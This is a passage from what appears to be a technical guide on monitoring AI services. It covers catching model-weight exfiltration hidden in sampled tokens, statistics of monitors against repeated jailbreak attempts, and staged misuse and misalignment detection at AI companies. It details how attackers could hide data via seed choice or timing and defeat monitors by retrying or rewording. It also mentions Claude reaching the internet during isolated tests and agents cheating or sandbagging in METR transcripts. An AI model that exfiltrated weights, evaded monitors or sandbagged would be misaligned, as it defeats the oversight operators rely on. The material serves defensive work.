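Rinberg and colleagues tested the defense on four Llama and Qwen models, using 500 prompts from real conversations and up to 500 tokens per answer. With the likelihood score alone, about 0.1% of correctly drawn tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible score, as did many implausible tokens. Lowering the threshold enough to accept the correct tokens would have meant accepting all of those implausible ones too.

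A second test ranks each token by its logit before any noise is added. A token that fails the likelihood test but ranks among the top eight counts as suspicious, and an attacker can send at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits through it. A token that fails both tests counts as dangerous. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited leakage to roughly 0.08 bits per token, less than 0.5% of what an unchecked attacker could send. Stealing the weights would therefore take at least 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends one terabyte of text a day, it would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

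Rinberg and colleagues give two different false alarm rates for this result. Their abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while their list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. They probably meant the lower figure, because their graphs show the rate in percent. The difference matters because these rates are per token. If tokens were independent, a rate of 0.01% would produce a false alarm in 5% of honest 500-token answers, while a rate of 1% would produce one in 99% of them.

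Even the lower rate is a rough estimate, because Rinberg and colleagues had about 250,000 honest tokens, and 0.01% of these is only 25. An operator should measure the rate again on fresh traffic and wait for several flagged tokens from the same source before raising an alarm. The source could be an answer, a user or a machine. Rinberg and colleagues do not recommend a particular one, because an attacker could spread the data across any of them.

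The leakage figures were also measured on ordinary prompts. In August 2026, Kezins found in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* that hostile inputs can widen the tolerated variation and weaken the 200-fold slowdown.

### Secret spot checks

The operator does not have to replay every answer. Suppose it checks a random share π of them, and the attacker has altered k answers in ways that a replay would detect. The chance of catching at least one is

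1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

If the operator checks 1% of answers and the attacker has altered 300, the chance of checking at least one altered answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 460 altered answers, it is 99%. Since replaying an answer takes less computation than generating it, checking 1% of answers adds less than 1% to the total computation.

The formula assumes that a replay always detects an altered answer. If replays detect only half of the altered answers, the effective share is 0.5%, and the chance of detecting at least one among the 300 replayed answers falls to 78%.

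Spot checks work well against large thefts. An attacker who ignored the likelihood threshold and used all 16 bits per token would have sent only about 300 kilobytes of a one-terabyte model after 300 answers. Spot checks protect poorly against rare tampering, because an attacker who alters only ten answers has a 90% chance of going undetected. If one altered answer could do serious harm, the operator should replay every answer of that kind before sending it.

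The attacker must also be unable to change the records after learning which ones the operator will check. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an auditing system for cloud services in which the provider sends the customer a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The customer chooses what to check only after receiving the hashes. They also warn that if checks begin while the work is still going on, a provider may learn from their timing which parts the customer tends to inspect. Waiting until the provider has sent all the hashes avoids this.

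### What the bound takes for granted

The limit on hidden bits depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

| Assumption | What the attacker could do if it were false |
|---|---|
| The checking server runs the right code | Make it pass every answer |
| The log contains every answer exactly as users received it | Send altered answers and log honest ones |
| Nobody can predict or influence the choice of answers to check | Alter only the answers that will escape a check |
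| The attacker cannot choose the seeds | Select honest answers that happen to encode the data |
| Answers are the only way out of the server | Hide data in the timing of replies |
| The checking server cannot leak the weights | Steal them from there |

Replay assumes that the attacker cannot choose the seed. An attacker that can try 1,024 seeds for the same prompt and send whichever answer it likes can encode 10 bits (log₂ 1,024) in that choice, even though every token will match the replay. A trusted system outside the inference server should therefore generate the seeds, and the operator should limit and record restarts.

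Logging is also hard to secure, because an attacker who controls the server might control its logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices on the cables to record a hash of all data that enters or leaves a data center. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. A gateway would also remove signals that a replay could not detect, such as the timing of messages. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

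The same approach could help governments or companies verify an agreement on the use of AI hardware. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The party under inspection must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry out the results of secret work.

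### Using higher precision to leave less room for hiding

An attacker can hide data only where numerical noise could have changed the result, so reducing the noise strengthens the defense. One way to reduce it is to store numbers more precisely. Most language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, whereas ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven.

Jin and colleagues measured how much this helps a check of the model's activations. They recomputed groups of layers on different hardware and compared the numerical error with the smallest activation changes an attacker could use to alter the model's output. With bfloat16, the two were often about the same size, so no threshold could separate tampering from rounding without many false alarms. With 32-bit numbers, the error was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest successful attack. They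 recommend 32 bits as the minimum for checking inference.

They also note that an attacker would struggle to compute such a change quickly enough to answer a user in real time, though they do not count this as a guarantee. Higher precision should also reduce near-ties between tokens. If the noise in the logits were 1,000 times smaller, we would expect roughly 1,000 times fewer positions where it could change the choice. But 32-bit numbers take twice as much memory and slow the model down.

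A controlled environment also reduces the noise. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. Answers with identical text so far continued differently at about 5% of the points where they could have. When the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own server, the figure was 0.2%. The two models differ, but the large gap suggests that much of the variation in commercial services comes from how they run the model.

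Repeatable arithmetic can remove the noise completely. *EigenAI* reports a test in which two machines with H100 processors ran 1,000 prompts covering summaries, reasoning and code. The logits and tokens were identical bit for bit across 10,000 runs. The logits still differed by about one part in ten million between an H100 and an older A100. If the server and the trusted copy use the same type of processor and the same software, the operator can therefore treat any mismatch as an alarm, and the attacker has no tolerated variation in which to hide data.

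## Limiting attackers who try again and again

A low missed detection rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose an attacker needs one harmful answer to get past a monitor that misses 5% of them. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

where q is the missed detection rate per try. For 50 tries this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Halving the missed detection rate to 2.5% lowers the chance only to 72%, and getting it down to 5% would take a rate of about 0.1%.

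The operator's response to alarms matters as much as the threshold. If the first alarm ends the attacker's access, the attacker succeeds only if the first try passes, which has a 5% chance. If the third alarm ends access, the attacker gets up to three tries, and the chance that one passes is 14% (1 − 0.95³).

Refusals by the monitored model don't change these figures if they raise no alarm. Suppose the model complies with a dangerous request 40% of the time and the monitor catches 95% of harmful answers. Each try has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer that passes the monitor, a 38% chance of an alarm and a 60% chance of a refusal. The attacker can continue after a refusal, so the chance of a pass before the first alarm is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.38), which is still 5%. Refusals only increase the average number of tries before a pass or an alarm, unless the monitor also raises alarms on the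 requests themselves.

The alarm also has to take effect before the next try. If the monitor reads logs an hour later and the attacker makes 50 tries in that hour, the chance of success is back to 92%. New accounts weaken the limit too. An attacker with ten accounts, each allowed three alarms, gets 30 tries and a 79% chance of success.

### Why an average miss rate can mislead

Two monitors with the same average missed detection rate can differ greatly in how well they withstand retries. This table shows the average chance of at least one pass when an attacker repeats the same input, for three monitors that each miss 1% of unsafe inputs on the first try:

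| Tries on the same input | Every input passes 1% of the time | Rates vary widely between inputs | One input in 100 always passes, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

For a given average pass rate, repeating an input helps the attacker most when every input is equally likely to pass the monitor. If the rates are uneven, most passes come from a few inputs that already pass often, so extra tries add little, and the other inputs rarely pass even when repeated.

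But an attacker can also change the input. Against the monitor in the last column, 100 different inputs chosen at random have a 63% chance of including one that passes, and the attacker can then reuse that input and pass every time. An operator therefore needs to know how much the verdict varies on each input and how much the miss rate varies between inputs. One run per input gives an average miss rate of 1% in all three cases, so the operator has to run each unsafe input many times to distinguish them.

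*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports uneven rates of this kind in data on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. The data covered 159 harmful requests to several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. On any one request, the chance that every try fails shrank exponentially with the number of tries. That chance, averaged over all requests, fell much more slowly because a few requests had tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so no resistant requests slowed the average.

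### Estimating how risk grows with the number of tries

Running every test input thousands of times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from fewer tries. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. (The middle column of the table uses α = 0.1 and β = 9.9.) For a large number of tries N, the share of requests on which every try has failed is then approximately

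C / Nᵅ

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. To make a forecast, the tester runs each request n times, finds the α and β that best fit the numbers of successes, and extrapolates from the observed result:

success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n/N)ᵅ

Suppose attackers succeed on 70% of requests within 100 tries, and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1⁰·⁴, or 88%.

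A simpler estimate tends to be too low because it treats each request's observed success rate as exact. For example, it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable, but a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 tries and a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. In tests with three attack methods, two models and two judges, the simpler estimate of the success rate after 1,000 tries was off by an average of 12.04 percentage points, compared with 1.66 points for the beta method, which used the same 100 tries per request.

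The number of tries can also reverse the ranking of attacks or monitors. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. An operator who compares two monitors by their single-try miss rates could therefore choose the one that is weaker against persistent attackers.

Feng and colleagues measured how often a model gave harmful answers. An operator can apply the same calculation to a monitor's misses, but has to fit α and β again, because their values hold only for the requests, attack method, model and judge that were tested. The tries may also be correlated, which Broadwater warns about for repeated sampling in general.

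Forecasting the risk from an attacker who tries many different inputs requires a different method, because the risk comes mostly from the worst input, the one most likely to produce a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each input's probability p of producing a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the ten highest values. It assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides −ln p for the worst input by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has a probability of one in a million (−ln p = 13.8), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (−ln p = 9.2). The factor is then 1.5, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 inputs and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

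When Jones and colleagues used 900 inputs to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn an operator that a failure is likely at scale, but too rough for setting a threshold. The forecasts also depend on which inputs happen to be in the test set and on later inputs coming from the same distribution.

Attackers do not have to meet that assumption. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and the monitor fixed and measured miss rates from below 1% to 23%, depending on how they generated the test attacks. A calibrated miss rate therefore does not carry over to an attacker who adapts.

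### What strict limits do to an honest heavy user

Ending access after a few alarms stops attackers, but it also locks out honest people who use the service a lot. At a false alarm rate of 1% per message, an honest user who sends 1,000 messages will trigger about ten alarms. This user would almost certainly lose access if the limit were one alarm, and would have a 99.7% chance of losing it if the limit were three.

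The operator could instead lower the false alarm rate. Keeping this user's chance of three alarms below 1% would require a rate of about 0.04% per message, and a rule that acts on the first alarm would require 0.001%. Thresholds that strict would usually miss many more attacks, so the operator needs defenses that treat ten scattered alarms differently from ten in a row.

### Reusing the verdict for an identical input

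If a monitor makes a fresh random decision each time, an attacker can get past it by resending the same input. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. A random classifier that is right with probability p on each try is right on all N tries with probability pᴺ, while a deterministic one gives the same answer every time.

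In one experiment, an image classifier added random noise to its input. Its accuracy against a persistent attacker fell steadily with the number of attempts when it drew fresh noise for each one, but did not change when it reused the same noise. The difference remained even when each decision combined 100 noisy copies of the image.

A monitor can get the same protection by storing its verdict and returning it whenever the same input arrives. The attacker who resends one input 50 times then has a 5% chance of success instead of 92%. If all accounts share the stored verdicts, opening a new account does not help the attacker. The stored input should include the earlier conversation, because the same message can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another.

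If the monitor reads the model's answers, the operator has to store each answer along with its verdict, because a repeated request would otherwise produce a new answer that the old verdict does not cover. Returning the stored answer prevents users from getting a different answer to the same question, so an operator might do this only for inputs that scored near the threshold.

An honest user who sends 1,000 different messages still gets about ten false alarms when verdicts are reused. For someone whose software sends the same harmless message 1,000 times, reusing verdicts replaces about ten false alarms with a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. The operator therefore needs a way to correct a stored verdict. Storing only the alarms and rechecking everything else would be worse, because the first false alarm would occur after about 100 messages on average, and the stored verdict would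 then block the remaining 900 or so.

Exact repeats are common enough to make this worthwhile. Among the 1.5 million user messages described in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), 37.4% of flagged messages were identical to an earlier flagged one. Many of the flags were for swearing or sexual content, so the share could differ for dangerous requests. Anyone who changes a single word still gets a new verdict, though the operator can ignore trivial differences such as extra spaces.

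### Keeping the monitor's randomness secret

An older argument for randomness comes from Yang (2018), *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*. Spammers guess which features a filter uses and change those features in their messages. Yang made the filter's training and decisions partly random so that spammers could not predict what it would check. This improved the filter's robustness in tests on spam and network intrusions.

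Yang's argument is compatible with the Nag Factor, because randomness can be secret without changing every time. The operator can compute the monitor's random seed from the input and a secret key. The same input then always gets the same verdict, but nobody without the key can work out the verdict in advance.

Results from Lucas and colleagues suggest that secrecy matters because an attacker who knows a fixed noise pattern can sometimes tailor an input to it. The researchers attacked three image defenses with full knowledge of how each worked. For two, fixing the noise made almost no difference. The third correctly classified 88% of attacked images with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between three patterns restored accuracy to 88%.

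A secret seed does not increase false alarms, so the honest heavy user still triggers about ten of them. But it does little against an attacker who rewords the request, because each version gets a new seed and possibly a new verdict. With 50 versions and independent verdicts, the chance that at least one passes is again 92%. The operator should also keep the monitor's scores private, since an attacker could use them to see which changes help.

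### Any flag or a majority

The monitor can also read each output several times and combine the verdicts. Suppose a single reading misses 5% of harmful outputs and flags 1% of safe ones, and the errors are independent between readings:

| Rule | Missed detection rate per output | Chance of a pass in 50 tries | False alarms in 1,000 honest messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 5% | 92% | 10 |
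| Alarm if any of five readings flags | 0.00003% | 0.002% | 49 |
| Alarm if at least three of five flag | 0.1% | 6% | 0.01 |

Under these assumptions, the majority rule is clearly better for honest users and still reduces the attacker's chance of passing from 92% to 6%. Raising an alarm on any flag nearly eliminates passes but causes five times as many false alarms as a single reading.

Real errors are often not independent. If the judge always misses the same 5% of harmful outputs and always flags the same 1% of safe ones, all three rules give the results in the first row.

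### Accumulating evidence for each account

An honest heavy user and an attacker may trigger the same number of alarms, but at very different rates. An operator can use this difference by keeping an e-process, the running measure of evidence described earlier, for each account.

Suppose honest accounts trigger alarms on 1% of their messages, and the operator wants to catch accounts that do so on 10%. As in the earlier example with repeated samples, each alarm multiplies the evidence by 10 and each message without one multiplies it by 0.91. The operator restricts an account when its evidence reaches 1,000, and three alarms in a row are enough to get there. If an honest user triggers ten evenly spaced alarms in 1,000 messages, the 99 messages between one alarm and the next divide the evidence by about 12,500, so it never gets close to 1,000. By Ville's inequality, at most 0.1% of honest accounts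 will ever reach 1,000, however many messages they send.

A simpler rule restricts an account after five alarms within its last 50 messages. This table compares the options for an attacker who sends only harmful requests from a new account:

| When the account loses access | Attacker's chance of a pass | Honest heavy user's chance of losing access within 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 92% in 50 tries | 0% |
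| After the first alarm | 5% | over 99.9% |
| After the third alarm | 14% | 99.7% |
| After the 20th alarm | 64% | 0.3% |
| When the evidence reaches 1,000 | 14% | at most 0.1% |
| After five alarms in 50 messages | 23% | at most 1.5% |

The e-process stops this attacker as quickly as a three-alarm limit and almost never restricts the honest user. A simple alarm limit would have to be set at 20 to be about as lenient toward the honest user, which would give the attacker a 64% chance of succeeding.

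A history without alarms makes the e-process slower to respond to later ones, as it does within a conversation. After 50 messages without an alarm, the evidence has fallen to about 0.009, so an account needs six alarms in a row to reach 1,000, and the attacker's chance rises to 26%. The 50-message rule avoids this problem because it ignores older messages. An operator could run both rules.

Both rules also assume that honest users have a false alarm rate of about 1%. A nurse whose legitimate questions trigger alarms 5% of the time would typically reach 1,000 after about 280 messages. Calibrating on the full histories of real heavy users, including people who work on sensitive topics, would reveal this problem. The risk of closing such an account by mistake is also a good reason to have a person review accounts before they are closed.

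Counting alarms does not help when no single conversation is suspicious enough to raise one. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) address this by recording what a user has obtained over many conversations. Experts first list the components of a harmful project, such as a phishing kit. The system marks a component as obtained once any of the user's conversations has produced it, and raises an alarm when the user has enough components of one project.

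*Magnet* argues against averaging harm scores over a user's history, because harmless conversations dilute the few that matter. If 1,000 conversations score 0.05 and three score 0.9, the average is 0.053, barely higher than for a harmless account. In *Magnet*, harmless conversations and repeats leave a user's list unchanged.

The drawback is that an honest user's list also only grows. Suppose a project has ten components, such as a login page or code for sending email, and each has a 0.1% chance of appearing in an ordinary conversation. After 1,000 conversations, an honest user has an 88% chance of having at least half of them on the list. An operator would need to let old entries expire, or calibrate the alarm on long histories from honest users.

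Isak and Dressman track a single user ID and assume attackers do not spread their work over several accounts. An operator can link accounts that share a payment card or network address, but this may combine the alarms of many honest people in the same company or university. A limit on total alarms would then restrict them quickly, so the operator should compare the group's alarm rate with that of similar groups.

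### Voting over randomly altered copies

Randomized smoothing aims to make small changes to an input useless to an attacker, however many they try. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a version for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take the most common result.

The observed share of votes is only an estimate, so the method uses a lower bound on the true share. It returns the winning verdict if this bound is above one half and abstains otherwise. If 90 of 100 copies get the same verdict, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.84, so the method returns that verdict. A 55–45 split gives a bound of about 0.46, so it abstains. With 100 copies at this confidence level, the winning verdict needs at least 59 votes.

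The bound also shows how far an attacker could move the image without changing the majority. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the safe distance is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the lower bound on the winning share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.84, R is just under σ. This works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote share cannot fall below one half.

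Within that distance, an attacker can't change the true majority, however many times they try. But each verdict comes from a random sample of copies, so it can still be wrong. If each verdict has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 fresh verdicts could be 63%. The operator should divide the permitted error by the number of tries allowed, and reuse the same noise for identical inputs.

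The operator also has to decide what happens when the method abstains. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force an abstention by crafting an input that nearly splits the vote. If the monitor let every such input through, the attack would succeed, but raising an alarm on every abstention would flag honest users too. On ordinary photographs, with a 0.1% error limit, the method abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. If text had the same rates and the monitor used 100 copies of each message, our heavy user would get 120 abstentions in 1,000 messages. Sending these messages to a stronger check is probably the best compromise.

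The larger obstacle is computation time. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, and certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies this slowness as the method's main weakness, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the usual number of copies impractical for large models.

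Nobody can add a small amount of normally distributed noise to a word, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes deleting random parts of the text instead. It also notes that a service's own instructions to the model have to stay unchanged.

### SmoothLLM and later guarantees

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the model. A judge decides whether each answer is harmful, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

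The method worked well against attacks of the time that depended on an exact string, because a few changes usually broke the string. With more than six copies, the success rate of one such attack fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Against an attack written in ordinary language, the method only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Honest users got worse answers. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Heavier changes could also cause false alarms, because the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as harmful.

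To guarantee a success rate for the defense, Robey and colleagues had to assume that an attack always fails once k or more characters of its string have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on Vicuna and Llama 2 and found that the attacks weakened gradually instead. In one case, the fitted curve gave an attack success rate of 9.7% after ten changes and levelled off at about 4%.

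They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters are changed. In their example, k is 6 and ε is 5%. If the defense changes 24 characters in a 240-character prompt that contains a 100-character attack string, at least six of the changes fall within the string about 98% of the time. The attack therefore fails on each copy with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, and it almost always fails on a majority of ten copies.

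This calculation can be wrong in the same way as an average miss rate, because the 5% is an average over many attacks. If it means that one attack string in 20 still works after nearly every random change, voting will not stop that string, and an attacker who finds it can keep using it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the changes are secret and that the attacker does not adapt to them, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

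Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, try to reduce the harm to honest users by repairing each altered copy, for example by paraphrasing it, before the model reads it. They also give a general condition for any defense that takes a majority vote over N copies. To resist an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that each copy resists with probability

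a ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ten copies and ε = 5%, the formula requires each copy to resist 89% of the time. An exact binomial calculation requires only about 70%, so the formula is cautious when there are few copies. With 100 copies, the formula requires 62%.

Adding copies doesn't help if an attacker finds an input for which a is below one half, and the operator can estimate a only for attacks it already has. The operator can still use the share of harmful votes as a monitor's score and calibrate the threshold on honest messages. The false alarm guarantee would then hold even when the guarantee of resistance to attacks fails.

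## Running the alarms day to day

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, so an operator should start from the number of alarms its reviewers can handle. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 78% power and a false alarm rate of 1% per conversation would raise 78 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 105 people working eight hours a day.

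If the team can read only 500 alarms a day, the false alarm rate has to be below 0.05% per conversation. The daily number varies by chance, so the operator should aim for an average of about 450. If alarms are independent, the number will then exceed 500 on roughly one day in 100. Under the earlier calibration rules, guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 0.05% with 90% confidence takes at least 4,600 safe conversations. A threshold this strict will also miss more harmful conversations.

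The operator could instead rank conversations by score and read the top 500 each day. This keeps the workload constant, but during a large attack the 501st conversation may be as dangerous as the first.

### Why most alarms are false

A false alarm rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of alarms are false. In this example 99.2% of them are, because safe conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. If b is the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), w is the power and α is the false alarm rate, then

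share of alarms that are false = (1 − b)α / ((1 − b)α + bw)

This table applies the same monitor to a million conversations with different base rates:

| Harmful conversations | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 390,000 | 5,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 99.2% |

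Test sets often contain about as many harmful cases as safe ones, but harmful cases can be much rarer in use. If a monitor's alarms are nearly always right on the test set, almost all of its alarms can still be false in use, even though its power and false alarm rate are the same.

### Adding a second check

A second check can review just the conversations the monitor flagged. If it has 90% power, a 1% false alarm rate and errors independent of the monitor's, it leaves about 70 true alarms and 100 false ones. Two people could read these in a day.

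Staged review also saves money, because only a small share of the traffic reaches the expensive checks. If the monitor costs $0.0001 per conversation, the second check $0.05 and a human review $5, running all three stages costs about $1,450 a day. Running the second check on every conversation would cost $50,000 a day, as would having people review every alarm from the monitor.

These savings depend on the two checks making different mistakes. Both might mistake legitimate security research for an attack, for example. The next table keeps the second check's overall false alarm rate at 1% but changes how far its false alarms overlap with the monitor's:

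| Overlap between the false alarms | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70 | 100 | 59% |
| Both checks always misread a fifth of the monitor's false alarms | 70 | about 2,060 | 97% |
| Both checks flag the same safe conversations | 70 | about 10,000 | 99% |

To find the overlap, the operator should run the second check on a sample of the monitor's false alarms. If it flags 40 of 200, about 2,000 of the 10,000 will reach the reviewers. The second check's false alarm rate on random safe conversations would not show this overlap. The operator should also choose the second check's threshold using safe conversations that set off the monitor, since those are the only safe ones it will read.

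A second check of this kind cannot recover the 22 harmful conversations that the monitor missed. To catch those, the operator has to run both checks on all traffic and raise an alarm if either one flags a conversation. If the two checks' errors are independent, this misses 2.2% of harmful conversations but produces nearly 20,000 false alarms. If the monitor also misses everything the second check misses, the combination misses 10%.

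### What Anthropic and OpenAI use

The 78% and 1% in the example come from a system in use at Anthropic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The software adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory, so Claude only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens.

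At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, not power as defined here. Suppose the classifier flags no harmless conversations but catches only 80 of every 100 harmful ones. Self-assessment would catch about 62 of those 80 and an unknown number of the other 20, so its power could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

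O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that has persuaded the model to help may also affect its judgment of the conversation. A separate moderation model may understand less, but it has not been subjected to the same persuasion. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model cannot override. Zhang and colleagues also use self-assessment alongside other checks, and report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is good evidence that self-assessment misses different cases than the other checks do, but it doesn't show that self-assessment catches everything.

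Using a separate model does not guarantee independence either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI agents to study about 1,300 transcripts of a hacking incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the reviewed agent's point of view without questioning it.

OpenAI uses more stages to watch for misaligned behavior in its own internal traffic. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (layer 0), a model-based reviewer (layer 1), an investigative agent (layer 2) and automated investigation (layer 3), followed by a human response. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it works. It adds almost no computation, so it suits the stage that handles the most traffic. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated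 attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat it. Testing on recorded incidents can show whether the monitors would catch a known failure again, while auditing current traffic can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to simulate.

Staged review also works for searching old records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. A first scan looked for signs such as public IP addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, fewer than 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

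Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the search catches such incidents. A search that catches only half of them would find all four 6% of the time. The known incidents may also have helped Anthropic decide what to search for, in which case they would be easier to find than unknown ones.

The published results use different standards of truth:

| System | Result | Measured against |
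|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 | 78% of flagged conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate | A stronger classifier's verdicts |
| Best AI auditors tested by Hall and Thompson | Nearly all cheating on benchmark tasks and about 80% of deliberate underperformance, at a 5% false positive rate | Labels from METR's collection of agent transcripts |
| Anthropic's search for internet access | Four of four incidents | Incidents already known |

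The 80% figure needs particular caution because researchers typically produced those transcripts by telling a model to sabotage its work and then removing the instruction from its recorded reasoning. A model that underperforms without being told to may leave different traces.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

Reviewers may care more about the share of alarms on their list that are false than about the share of safe conversations that raise an alarm. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to claims about a model's behavior. The false discovery proportion is the number of false alarms on a list divided by the total number of alarms, or 0 if the list is empty. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over repeated use. If the rate is limited to 10%, a particular list can still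 contain more than 10% false alarms, as long as the average is no higher than 10%.

The e-value Benjamini–Hochberg procedure enforces such a limit. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing is wrong, such as an account's e-process at the end of the day. The operator sorts K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

E₍ₖ₎ ≥ K / (α × k)

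where E₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest e-value and α is the limit on the false discovery rate. The operator then acts on the top k cases. Suppose there are ten accounts and the limit is 10%:

| Rank | Evidence against the account | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 33 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 or less | 17 to 10 |

The operator acts on the top three accounts. A threshold of 10 for every account would also have caught the fourth, but it limits each innocent account's chance of a false alarm, not the share of false alarms on the list. A threshold of 100 would limit the chance of any false alarm to 10%, but would have caught only one account. The operator's procedure remains valid even when the accounts' evidence is related, as it would be if several accounts belonged to one company.

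The requirement is very strict when harms are rare. To list 70 of a million conversations with a 10% limit, the operator needs evidence of about 143,000 for each. A harmful conversation is 78 times as likely as a safe one to trigger the monitor and 90 times as likely to trigger the second check. If their errors are independent, the combined evidence is only 78 × 90 = 7,020, so the procedure would list none of these conversations. A third independent check like the second would raise the evidence to about 632,000 and leave 63 true alarms and one false one.

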